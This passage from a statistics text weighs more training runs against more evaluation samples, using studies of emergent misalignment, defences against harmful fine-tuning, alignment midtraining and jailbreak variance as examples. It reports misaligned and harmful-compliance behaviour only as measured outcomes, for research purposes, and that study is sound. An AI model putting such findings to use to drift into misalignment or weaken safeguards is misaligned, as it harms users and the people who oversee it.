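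| Model | Effect with first seed | Effect with second seed | p-value for the difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) | about 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) | about 0.49 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) | about 0.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | about 0.005 |

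None of the three "inconsistent" models has seeds that differ significantly. Among the nine models with figures that allow the test, the clearest difference between seeds is in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where one seed made the insecure copy look worse and the other made it look better. With so many models to compare, one such result is only moderate evidence. Squaring each model's difference in standard errors and adding the nine values gives about 17. Sampling noise alone would give 9 on average, and 17 or more about one time in twenty. Without Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the total is about 9, which is close to what noise would produce.

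These tests may miss real differences between seeds because their standard errors are too large for a claim about these 240 sentences. Every run completed the same sentences, but the standard errors count variation between prompts as noise.

For some models, part of the problem was too few samples. With ratings from 0 to 10 and 720 outputs counted on each side, the standard error can't exceed about 0.26, but the p-values for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded outputs marked as code, and for the first seed, at least one of the two copies must have had fewer than 50 outputs that counted. A larger evaluation of the same models would have made that comparison much clearer. The study therefore supports more runs mainly because two are too few to measure an average effect. The disagreement between seeds is only weak evidence for more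 runs.

Schreiber and Goldstein's practical advice, to stop training before misalignment appears, depends on the same pairs of seeds. For Qwen3-235B, the last point without a significant effect came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, when the models had learned 97% and 75% of the coding task, respectively. A developer who had tried only the first seed would have been misled about when to stop and how much of the task the model would have learned by then.

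### A ranking that changed with the seed

Model immunization is training a developer does before releasing a model, to slow down anyone who later fine-tunes it on harmful data. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared their method, BECON, with an earlier one, RepNoise, in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. They applied each defence to Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned the resulting model on harmful examples as an attacker would, and asked it 699 malicious questions. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that a classifier flagged as harmful, so a lower score means a better defence.

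Nguyen and colleagues varied the strength of the attack in their main comparison but used one seed. RepNoise did much better than BECON in two of the settings, so they ran those two again with more seeds. In one, the attacker made 20 passes through the harmful data. In the other, the attacker's learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was 0.00005.

| Attack | Defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean | Standard deviation |
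|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 14.8 |
| 20 passes | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 | 1.7 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 | 20.1 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 0.8 |

With the first seed and 20 passes, RepNoise led by 11.7 points. If the 699 answers are the only source of error, that lead is more than five standard errors and would be highly significant in a conventional test. But BECON led with both of the other seeds. Testing the first pair of models on a hundred times as many questions would have made the team more confident in a ranking that the next two pairs reversed. This is the most direct evidence of the four for more training runs, because it involves an actual choice between two methods and the extra runs changed the answer.

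With three seeds, there is no longer evidence that RepNoise is better than BECON, but the results don't establish that BECON is better either. In the 20-pass setting, the means differ by 6.8 points with a standard error of about 8.6, almost all of it from RepNoise. In the other setting, the means are nearly equal.

The choice of settings also favoured BECON. Nguyen and colleagues repeated only the two settings where it had trailed by the most. Extreme results are usually less extreme when repeated, so repeating only a method's worst results tends to make it look better.

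More training runs would help most for RepNoise. When training uses most of the compute, each arm of a comparison should get runs in proportion to its standard deviation. The standard deviations are 14.8 for RepNoise and 1.7 for the other arm, so RepNoise should get about nine of every ten further runs.

### Selected cases and the reply

These four studies may have attracted attention because their seeds gave different results or because retraining mattered so much. A team that trains three seeds and gets nearly the same score each time has little to publish. The studies can therefore show that run-to-run spread is sometimes large, but not how often.

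The same studies contain cases where extra runs would have added little. BECON's scores had a standard deviation of less than 2 points across seeds in both settings, about what would be expected from sampling 699 answers alone. In a test on another model, Nguyen and colleagues found that one component of BECON cut the harmful score by 11 to 27 points, depending on the task. The standard deviation across three seeds was at most 1.5 points, so any single run would have led to the right conclusion.

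The ratio of between-run to within-run variation also depends on the generator's settings and the metric. Image generators have a guidance setting that controls how strongly they follow the requested category. When *The FID Lottery* tuned this setting separately for every evaluation, the ratio fell from 3.2 to 1.87. For another metric, Inception recall, which measures how much of the variety in real photographs the generated images cover, sampling noise exceeded the variation between runs. The paper attributes this to the way recall is calculated, since it depends on distances between the images in each generated set. An experimenter who reports recall therefore needs more samples.

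Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, give the widest view of how much the spread across seeds can vary between tasks. They fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a much smaller and older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. The standard deviation of the scores, which they label a variance, was 0.07 points for judging whether two questions mean the same thing and 18.22 points for judging whether one sentence follows from another, so one rule for how many runs to do could not suit both tasks.

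Supporters of more runs can partly answer the objection that the examples of large spread were chosen for their instability. Zhou and colleagues took their tasks from two standard collections, GLUE and SuperGLUE, before anyone knew which would be unstable. The spread was above 1 point in five of the six SuperGLUE tasks, which is enough to change the result of a close comparison. The image models showed a spread of about 1 to 2% of the average FID at every size tested. Neither result comes from fine-tuning a current language model, so they don't establish how common large spreads are in that setting.

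Supporters of more runs can also cite the variation between metrics. If the spread can be almost nothing or 18 points, an experimenter needs some way to find out how large it is. Training set size is a poor guide, since Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.25 between it and the spread. If a second run scores far from the first, the experimenter has at least some warning that the spread is large.

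Training too few runs can also be a worse mistake than training too many. In the running example, using nine runs when the spread between runs is only 1 point adds about a third of a point to the standard error, while using a single run when the spread is 8 points adds more than 5. Only the team with nine runs can detect its mistake from its own scores, because estimating the spread requires more than one run.

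This reasoning is strongest for the step from one run to several, and it assumes that a team has the budget for them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, with a spread of 4.4 points, they would need about 11 seeds per recipe for a 90% chance of detecting a 6.3-point effect and about 40 for a 3.2-point effect, both more than their budget allowed.

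## The case for more samples from few runs

A team that cannot train 11 or 40 seeds per recipe can still learn a lot from one or two models. Supporters point out that many claims concern a particular model, that retraining often exceeds the budget, and that runs may differ less than their test scores suggest. Some also argue that the variation within one run can be used to bound the variation between runs.

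### Claims that need only one model

Run-to-run spread is irrelevant to an auditor who tests a single model before its release, so all the auditor's compute should go to samples.

The number of samples matters most when the behaviour is rare. If it appears in 1 of every 10,000 outputs, the chance that N independent outputs all lack it is 0.9999 to the power N. This falls to 5% when

N = ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

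If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 samples, an auditor needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 30,000 samples show nothing, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate on those prompts is below 1 in 10,000.

More training runs do not reduce this total. If every run of a recipe has the same rate, 3,000 samples from each of ten runs give the same 95% chance as 30,000 from one. In the running example, 30,000 samples would take 300 GPU-hours, more than the whole budget. One run with 18,000 samples would have an 83% chance of showing the behaviour. Nine runs with 222 samples each, the best plan for estimating the recipe's average, would have an 18% chance.

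The comparison changes if the runs have different rates and the claim is about the training recipe. Suppose one run in ten produces a model that shows the behaviour in 1 of every 1,000 outputs, and the other nine produce models that never show it. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, but 30,000 samples from a single run would reveal the behaviour only about 10% of the time, because the team would usually have trained a model that never shows it. Ten runs with 3,000 samples each would reveal it about 63% of the time.

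One model is also enough to prove that a recipe can produce a behaviour, but it gives little information about how often the recipe does so. If a single run shows the behaviour, the experimenter can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 5% of runs would. The experimenter must also check the positive cases. In 30,000 samples with about three real cases, an automatic judge that wrongly flags 1 output in 1,000 would produce about 30 false alarms.

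### When retraining is too expensive

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used a single model for most results in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, citing cost. Alignment midtraining continues a model's pretraining on documents about the values or rules it should follow, before developers train it to act as an assistant. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns each trading voyage to one of several competing crews. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a fairness charter, others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and control models on unrelated text.

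Each model went through up to 1 billion tokens (word fragments) of midtraining and, in the main pipeline, 100 million tokens of instruction training. The final stage, elicitation fine-tuning, used LoRA and only 2 to 10 million tokens to teach the task. Repeating the whole sequence would have taken far more compute than testing a finished model on more cases, so most conditions have one seed and 3,000 scored decisions.

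Their main result does not depend on knowing the run-to-run spread, τ, precisely. A charter-trained model followed the charter in 90% of decisions when the final examples fitted both motives, but in only 13% when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × τ, so a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 2.8τ. This 77-point fall would be significant even if τ were 27 points. The researchers also saw the reversal in separate training runs of two smaller models, where charter-following fell from 65% to 9% and from 75% to 5%, though these runs are not exact repeats.

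Smaller differences in the study are less certain. For example, charter midtraining raised a 27-billion-parameter model's compliance from 26% to 37% on two charter rules that appeared in midtraining but never in the final examples. That gain is significant only if the spread between training runs is below about 4 points.

The control models give a rough idea of the actual spread. After the same final fine-tuning, four control models with 27 billion parameters followed the charter in 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of decisions, a standard deviation of about 8 points. Four with 12 billion parameters scored 21%, 29%, 18% and 22%, a standard deviation of about 5. Sampling noise accounts for only about one point of this. The controls were trained on different amounts of unrelated text, but their scores don't rise or fall steadily with the amount. If compliance with the two untrained rules varies as much,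 an 11-point gain could easily be chance. Baines and colleagues describe the improvement as weak.

The researchers did repeat the final stage, producing five sets of fine-tuned models from the same midtrained models, which had 12 billion parameters and 16 million tokens of midtraining. Their appendix charts the results but gives no standard deviation and doesn't comment on how closely the five sets agree. Even close agreement would leave variation from midtraining unmeasured, because all five sets share the same midtrained models. The repeats therefore help assess the fall from 90% to 13%, which compares two fine-tunings of one midtrained model, but not the gain from 26% to 37%, which compares two midtrained models.

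Supporters of few runs can also argue that a few extra runs often cannot settle a small difference. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured a run-to-run standard deviation of about 5 points when training language models by reinforcement learning. With that spread, a team needs 16 seeds per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain, and nearly 100 for a 2-point gain. A team that can run only three seeds will not resolve a 2-point gain, so it may learn more by testing one model thoroughly. It then cannot claim that the recipe brings a 2-point gain, but it can still report how large τ would have to be to overturn its conclusion, as in the calculations above.

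### Differences that come from the test set

Keller Jordan argued in *Calibrated Chaos* (2023) that much of the apparent difference between runs comes from the limited size of the test set, and he called the variance between runs "harmless and inevitable". The paper later appeared under a more cautious title, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023).

Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times at each of four training lengths on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. At the full length, the models averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart, more than the usual gap between the two best published methods.

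To find out whether the lucky models were really better, Jordan split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that scored highest on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. The models were making different mistakes, and some happened to make fewer on a particular set of images.

Jordan then estimated how much the runs would differ on an unlimited supply of similar images. Let pᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i, and m the number of test images. If a model's error on one image tells nothing about its errors on others, the variance of test scores across runs is the sum of all the pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), divided by m². Any variance beyond that reflects real differences in quality:

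real variance ≈ variance of test scores − Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/m²

If errors were independent, the standard deviation would be 0.145 points, very close to the observed 0.149. The remaining variance corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. The corresponding figure for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, was 0.034.

The variance that Jordan removed is the σ²_run×prompt/(km) term in the variance formula for crossed designs, which comes from particular models responding unusually to particular prompts. Because both k and m are in the denominator, doubling the number of test items shrinks this term as much as doubling the number of runs does, and usually takes far less compute. Drawing more outputs for the same items does not shrink it, so a language-model team that relies on Jordan's argument must use its samples on new prompts. The argument also applies only to claims about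 prompts in general, not to a fixed list like the one in the running example.

Jordan found exceptions. Models trained for only four passes through the data, instead of 64, had a real spread of 0.52 points. ImageNet models had a real spread of 0.257 points when tested on sketches, over seven times the figure for ordinary photographs. The largest spread came from fine-tuning the language model BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Jordan fine-tuned the larger version 1,000 times and estimated a real spread of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version.

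These exceptions matter for experiments on language-model behaviour, which often use short fine-tuning and then test the model on prompts unlike its training data, as studies of emergent misalignment do.

### Later evidence from language models

Pretraining gives Jordan partial support. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their initial weights. They report that the standard deviation across seeds is generally well below the 95% confidence interval for a single model. But the half-width of a 95% interval is about two standard errors, so the comparison makes the seeds look less important than they are. Dividing the half-width by 1.96 puts the two figures on the same scale, in percentage points:

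| Benchmark | Standard deviation across seeds | Half-width of 95% interval | Standard error for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.41 | 1.99 | 1.02 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| ARC-C (science questions) | 0.80 | 2.74 | 1.40 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 0.60 | 1.04 | 0.53 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 0.87 | 1.07 | 0.55 |

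In five of the study's 14 such comparisons, the standard deviation across seeds exceeds the standard error. Independent errors cannot explain this, because they would keep it at or below the standard error. On BIG-Bench Hard, the excess implies that errors were correlated within runs, with an extra spread of about 0.7 points. All ten runs used the same data order, so varying the order as well might have increased the spread.

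*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Jordan likewise found similar averages but different mistakes. However, two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, and both had sudden jumps in training error.

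Results after further training are more mixed. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve models at programming and repeated three settings with three seeds each. Across seeds, the share of problems solved at the first attempt had a standard deviation of 0.5 points or less for models with 32 billion parameters, and about 0.7 to 1.0 for models with 7 billion. The settings differed much more in how their programs failed, for instance by running out of time or giving wrong answers. One run per setting would probably have been enough to show those differences correctly.

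*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports seed variation "of the same size as test-set variation". Scores on chrF++, which measures how closely a text matches a reference, had standard deviations of 0.62 to 0.97 points across seeds. The 95% interval for one run was 1.7 to 2.0 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 0.43 to 0.51. On this common scale, seed variation was larger than test-set variation. Several differences in chrF++ between models were significant when test items were the unit of evidence, but none were when seeds were the unit.

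Safety behaviour can also vary across runs when the test is large. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* measured how often 150 models failed to refuse harmful requests, with 20 responses to each of more than 3,200 prompts. The choice of pretraining data explained 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run 32%, and the seed for later training 19%. About half the variance was therefore among models with the same pretraining data and the same safety training. The intervals around these shares are wide, and the shares do not show how many percentage points the models differed by.

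Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, found that the spread across training runs differed greatly between tasks. They fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters that operates websites, to correct specific mistakes. Across five training runs, the models stopped at the right moment 97% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points. When the correction was to click a particular filter on a job site, the five success rates were 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. Each run had 21 test cases, so sampling noise was at most about 11 points. In their variance analysis, evaluation noise was close to zero and the training seed explained at most 10% of the variance. Most of the variance came from the draw of training data and from differences that remained even with the same data and seed. More evaluation samples would have helped almost not at all on the clicking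 task.

Jordan's conclusion therefore applies best to average accuracy on familiar tasks after long training. For fine-tuned behaviour, researchers need to show that the spread between runs is small on the specific task they are studying.

### Inferring the spread from inside one run

Verma argues that low variation within a trial can show, without a second run, that the variation between seeds must be small. The example is EAGLE-3, a method for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several words and a larger model checks them together. The more proposals the larger model accepts, the faster the text appears. Using one seed, Verma found that the average accepted length had a standard deviation of 0.082 across prompts, and that results changed by only 1.6 percentage points across temperatures, the settings that control how random the output is. Verma concluded from this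 that the result was accurate to about 2 points.

This does not follow in general. Samples from one run can be used to estimate μ + aᵢ, that run's true score, but not μ and aᵢ separately. The team's data could have come from a recipe that averages 20% with no run-to-run spread, or from a recipe that averages 12% and a run that landed 8 points above that average. Testing at several temperatures does not help, because the weights stay the same. The Greek models trained by Kirouane and Petrocheilos are a counterexample, with almost no variation within a run but a range of 7.7 points between runs.

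The inference also requires that the seed affect only things that vary from sample to sample within the run. This holds when the seed controls text generation rather than training, because the program makes fresh random choices for every prompt. Variation across prompts then predicts how much a repeat of the test would differ. Verma's figure is therefore sound as a claim about that pair of models, but showing what training such a draft model usually achieves would require more draft models.

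The assumption is also reasonable for throughput, the number of tokens a system produces per second. Throughput depends mainly on the model's size and structure, the hardware and the software. Two runs of one recipe have the same structure and perform nearly the same arithmetic for each token, so τ should be close to zero for both throughput and memory use. Repeated timings then capture most of the relevant variation, provided they cover the machines the claim is about. The assumption is less safe for the time per answer, because a seed can change how long a model's answers are.

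There is usually no such reason to expect a small τ for accuracy or behaviour. In the book's examples, Verma accepts single-seed results for throughput and accepted length, but not for a 2-point accuracy gain or a claim that a method is stable across runs. Verma also withdrew an earlier single-seed claim that storing weights in a 4-bit format during training did not reduce quality.

Jordan gives a similar shortcut with more evidence behind it. For binary classification, the variance of test scores across runs is approximately the error rate divided by 2m, which can be estimated from one model. The formula fit 511 tasks made from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. But it assumes that the real spread is negligible, so a team can't use the formula to test that assumption.

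### When few runs are enough

One run is enough when the claim is only about that trained model, or only that a behaviour is possible. It is also enough for measuring speed or memory use when the training seed could not plausibly affect the result.

A single run of each of two recipes can be enough to show that they differ if the gap between them is much larger than any plausible run-to-run spread. If comparable experiments suggest a spread of up to 8 points, the gap should exceed about 22 points. The 8-point limit must come from repeated runs of a similar setup, and that setup needs to be chosen carefully. Zhan and colleagues warn that the variance between runs can rise suddenly at particular training-set sizes, even as the amount of data grows.

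Taking more samples from a few runs is also the better use of compute when sampling noise clearly exceeds the run-to-run spread, as it did for the "acquired" verdict in the grid-world experiment. There should be at least two runs unless an outside estimate of the spread is available.

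## How well a small pilot measures the run-to-run spread

A team with no outside estimate of τ has to measure it, usually with a pilot of a few training runs. Three to five runs give only a rough value, which is often good enough for dividing a budget between runs and samples but is a poor basis for deciding how many runs a comparison needs.

### From run scores to τ

The measured scores of the runs vary with variance τ² + σ²/n, so an estimate of τ² needs the sampling part taken out:

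estimated τ² = s² − σ²/n

Here s² is the variance of the k measured scores, computed by dividing the sum of their squared deviations from the mean by k − 1. A few hundred samples within each run are enough to estimate σ² well.

Suppose the team in the running example trains three models, draws 200 samples from each and measures rates of 13%, 18% and 29%. The mean is 20%, the squared deviations are 49, 4 and 81, and s² is 67 squared points. The average of p(1 − p) over the three runs is about 0.156, so the sampling part is 0.156/200, or 7.8 squared points. Subtracting it from s² leaves 59.2, and the square root of that gives an estimate for τ of 7.7 points.

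If the rates had been 18%, 20% and 21%, s² would be 2.3 and the sampling part 7.9, so the estimate of τ² would be −5.6. A true variance can't be negative, but this estimate can be, because the runs sometimes land closer together than sampling noise alone would usually put them. With three runs of 200 samples each, the estimate is negative 63% of the time if the runs don't differ at all, 59% of the time if τ is 1 point, and 10% of the time if τ is 8 points. A negative estimate therefore suggests that the spread is small but doesn't rule out a large one.

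Researchers usually report a negative estimate as zero. But n* grows without bound as τ approaches zero, so the team should plan with an upper limit for τ. For the rates of 18%, 20% and 21%, the 95% interval for τ reaches 9.2 points, even though the three scores span only 3 points.

Raising the number of evaluation samples per run from 200 to 2,000 cuts the chance of a negative estimate from 10% to about 1%, but takes 54 GPU-hours. Two more training runs with 200 samples each would take 44 GPU-hours and cut the chance to 2%, and they would also make the estimate much more precise.

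### How wide the interval is

If scores follow a bell curve across runs, then (k − 1)s² divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of runs and s² is the sample variance. Degrees of freedom count the independent pieces of information about the spread, and there are k − 1 instead of k because the mean is estimated from the same runs. The 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation therefore depends only on s and k.

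| Runs in the pilot | 95% interval for the standard deviation, as multiples of the estimate | Same interval for the variance | Chance that the estimate is at most half the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.27 to 39 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.36 to 8.3 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.47 to 3.3 | 1% |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 | 0.63 to 1.8 | under 0.01% |

The multiples give an interval for the spread of measured scores. To convert it to an interval for τ, the team squares both ends, subtracts σ²/n from each and takes the square roots. For the rates of 13%, 18% and 29%, this gives 3 to 51 points. The upper end is useless, since true rates that average 20% can't have a standard deviation above 40 points. With three Greek seeds, Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured a spread of 4.4 points, but the true spread could be anything from 2.3 to 28.

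Small pilots also tend to underestimate the run-to-run spread. The estimate from three runs is below the true value 63% of the time, and the rarer overestimates are larger.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with cluster trials, which assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. A hospital corresponds to a training run and its patients to evaluation samples. *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?* (2015) simulated pilots of the sizes common in the literature and found that the main-trial sizes calculated from them were likely to be too small and very imprecise unless the pilot had many clusters and many participants. Pilots have stayed small. Simpson, Lewis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 170 of them in *Sample size calculations for pilot cluster-randomised controlled trial* and found a median of four clusters per arm, whether or not the researchers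 meant to estimate how much clusters differ.

Studies that set out to measure training randomness use far more runs. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) examines the separate effects of data order, initial weights and other random choices on text classifiers. Its results became stable at ten runs repeated under 20 settings of the other choices, or 200 runs in all.

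The multiples in the table don't hold if the scores don't follow a bell curve, which can happen when a recipe occasionally produces a very different model. Three or five scores are too few to check whether they follow one. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, a paper on reinforcement learning, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) showed that the stated error rates of standard tests can be inaccurate when the tests' assumptions don't hold.

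### A variance ratio that fell from 71 to 1.2

*AQLoRA* (Islam, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of an experimenter misjudging the run-to-run spread from three seeds. QLoRA is a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits, but it trains more slowly. Islam's method, AQLoRA, keeps some layers in 16 bits to regain speed. Islam fine-tuned phi-1.5, a 1.4-billion-parameter model, with each method and averaged its accuracy over eight commonsense tests.

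With the first three seeds, QLoRA scored 74.74, 74.71 and 74.80, while AQLoRA scored 74.88, 75.11 and 74.35. AQLoRA's variance was 71 times as large (p = 0.03), so it looked far less reproducible. The fourth QLoRA run scored 74.30, which raised QLoRA's standard deviation from about 0.05 to 0.23, and the variance ratio fell to 1.9. With six seeds per method, the ratio was 1.2.

The chi-squared interval for an estimate of 0.05 from three runs extends up to 0.29, which includes the 0.22 that QLoRA's six runs gave. A ratio of two such estimates is even less reliable. With three runs per method, one variance has to be 39 times the other before the difference is significant at the 5% level. Islam's ratio exceeded that threshold and still did not persist.

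An underestimated spread can also make a difference between averages look too certain. When Islam added a different scaling rule, rsLoRA, to both methods, AQLoRA led by 0.29 points with three seeds (p = 0.005) and by 0.32 points with six (p = 0.14). The p-value rose because the standard deviations had grown from about 0.06 to about 0.35. Islam writes that there was no sign of the problem in the three-seed results, but the interval around a three-run estimate of 0.06 extends to 0.38, so it already included the larger value.

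### Dividing a budget and planning a comparison

An error of this kind usually does little harm to the division of a fixed budget, because the standard error changes slowly near the best split. If the pilot estimates τ as 4 points when it is really 8, the team trains eight models instead of nine, and the true standard error rises from 2.8 points to 2.9. Even an estimate of 1 point would lead to five runs and a standard error of 3.6 points.

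Counting the pilot runs towards the final result further limits the damage from underestimating τ. If a team estimates τ at zero after three runs, and so uses the rest of its budget for samples from those three models, its standard error is 4.6 points instead of the 8.0 from one model.

Planning a comparison is much less forgiving, because the number of runs required grows with the square of the spread. In the formula that Verma uses,

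runs per arm = 2(z₁ + z₂)² × s²/Δ²

where s is the standard deviation of scores across runs and Δ is the difference the experimenter wants to detect. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. With a spread of 5 points, a 3-point gain takes 44 seeds per arm. If that 5 had come from a three-run pilot, the 95% interval for the number of seeds would run from 12 to more than 1,700.

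Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference and draws enough samples to make sampling noise negligible. If the true run-to-run spread is 8 points, a t-test needs 12 runs per arm. A team that believes the spread is 4 points will plan four runs per arm, and its chance of detecting the difference will be only about 32%. A calculation that treats the spread as known gives 42%, which is too high because the team has to estimate the spread from its eight runs, and that raises the threshold for significance. A team that believes the spread is 16 points will plan about 42 runs per arm, about 30 more than it needs.

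### Pooling the variance across recipes

A team that tests several recipes can combine their spreads into one estimate. It multiplies each recipe's variance by its degrees of freedom, adds the results and divides by the total degrees of freedom. Six recipes with three runs each give 12 degrees of freedom, which narrows the 95% interval to between 0.72 and 1.65 times the estimate. That is as precise as 13 runs of one recipe.

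Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used this method to compare five changes to the design and training of small language models. Sengupta trained 16 combinations of the changes from scratch with two seeds each, then trained one combination with three more seeds. Half the squared difference between two runs of the same combination estimates the variance with one degree of freedom. The 15 pairs therefore gave 15 degrees of freedom, and the set of five runs gave another four, for a total of 19. The pooled standard deviation of the models' prediction error on new text was 0.0036, with a 95% interval from 0.0027 to 0.0053. With only a single pair, the upper limit of the interval would be 32 times the estimate.

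Before repeating any runs, Sengupta estimated the noise from the differences between combinations, using a method that assumes most changes have no effect. The estimated standard deviation was near 0.020, almost six times too high, because many of the changes did have effects. With that estimate, only three of the five changes were distinguishable from the noise. The repeats showed that a fourth also helped, and that several changes affected one another.

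Pooling assumes that all the recipes have the same spread and that their errors are independent. Sengupta notes that two seeds can't establish equal variances, and that combinations with the same seed were trained on the same data, so their errors may be correlated. If one seed's data is easier for every combination, the 15 pairs provide fewer than 15 independent pieces of evidence.

Pooling assumes that every recipe has the same spread, which is a strong assumption for fine-tuning. In the immunization experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the two defences had standard deviations of 14.8 and 1.7 points under one attack. Pooling them gives 10.5, which is too low for the first and six times too high for the second. Pooling also doesn't help when the unusual runs are missing from every arm. Islam's two methods with rsLoRA scaling have a pooled three-seed standard deviation of 0.06, with an upper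 limit of 0.18, but six seeds gave about 0.34. A team should therefore pool only similar recipes, such as several datasets with the same base model and settings, and check that no recipe's runs are much more scattered than the rest.

Earlier experiments are another source of information about the spread. Simpson and colleagues report the advice that a trial should not base its clustering estimate on a pilot alone. Williamson, Tishkovskaya and Wilson (2025), in *Hybrid sample size calculations for cluster randomised trials using assurance*, plan for the average power over a distribution of plausible values instead of relying on a single one. A team that considers spreads of 4, 8 and 12 points equally likely would need about 14 runs per arm to detect a 10-point difference with an average power of 80%. If the spread were 12 points, the power would be only 56%.

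### Planning on an upper limit

A more cautious team can plan as if the spread were at the upper end of what the pilot allows. Whitehead, Julious and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial*, describe this method, which Browne proposed for clinical trials. The planner replaces the pilot variance s² with

upper limit = (degrees of freedom/χ²) × s²

where χ² is a low percentile of the chi-squared distribution. Browne recommended an 80% limit, which uses the 20th percentile and gives the main trial at least its planned power in 80% of cases. Other researchers have used 95%. The number of runs in the main experiment grows by the same factor as the variance.

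| Runs in the pilot | Increase in runs with an 80% limit | Increase in runs with a 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 times | 19.5 times |
| 5 | 2.4 times | 5.6 times |
| 10 | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |

If the estimated spread from a five-run pilot is 8 points, planning with the 80% upper limit instead of the estimate raises the number of runs needed to detect a 10-point difference from 12 per arm to about 26. With the same estimate from a three-run pilot, the number rises to about 46. Few fine-tuning teams can do that many runs, so for them an upper limit is mainly useful for working out which differences their budget can reliably detect.

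Whitehead and colleagues prefer a less demanding adjustment by Julious and Owen, which keeps power at its target on average across possible pilots. For a three-run pilot and 80% power, it multiplies the number of runs by about 2.5. The experiment can still be underpowered if the pilot's estimate of the spread is far too low. In simulated trials, this adjustment came closest to the planned power, while the 95% limit overshot it by about 7 percentage points when the effect was large.

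With either adjustment, a larger pilot can reduce the total number of patients needed. Whitehead and colleagues give the example of a trial looking for a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. A pilot with 24 patients leads to a main trial of 760, for a total of 784, while a pilot with 46 leads to a main trial of 716, for a total of 762. They also found that making the pilot somewhat too large wastes fewer patients than making it too small.

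Their recommended pilots have between 10 and 75 patients per arm, depending on the size of the effect. These numbers don't carry over directly to training runs. A fine-tuning experiment often looks for differences larger than one run-to-run standard deviation, and the best pilot for differences that large is smaller. The minimum of ten patients is also partly for testing recruitment and other practical matters. The calculations also assume that the researchers discard the pilot data, which a fine-tuning team usually doesn't have to do.

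### Counting the pilot runs

An *internal pilot* is the first part of the main experiment. Researchers use it to estimate the variance and recalculate the sample size, then analyse all the data as one study. Wittes and Brittain proposed the approach in 1990, according to *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*.

Keeping the pilot runs in the final estimate saves a lot when each run takes a large amount of compute. In the running example, three pilot runs with 222 samples each use a third of the budget. If the team discards them, it has enough compute left for six runs and a standard error of 3.4 points, compared with nine runs and 2.8 points if it keeps them.

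A team can pool pilot runs with later runs only if both use the same training recipe and evaluation. If the team changes the learning rate after seeing the pilot, it can't pool the pilot runs. If it changes only the prompts, it can test the saved pilot models again with the new ones. *A tutorial on pilot studies* recommends that researchers plan any pooling of pilot and main data beforehand and describe it in the protocol. Otherwise they could choose whether to include the pilot based on whether it supports their conclusion.

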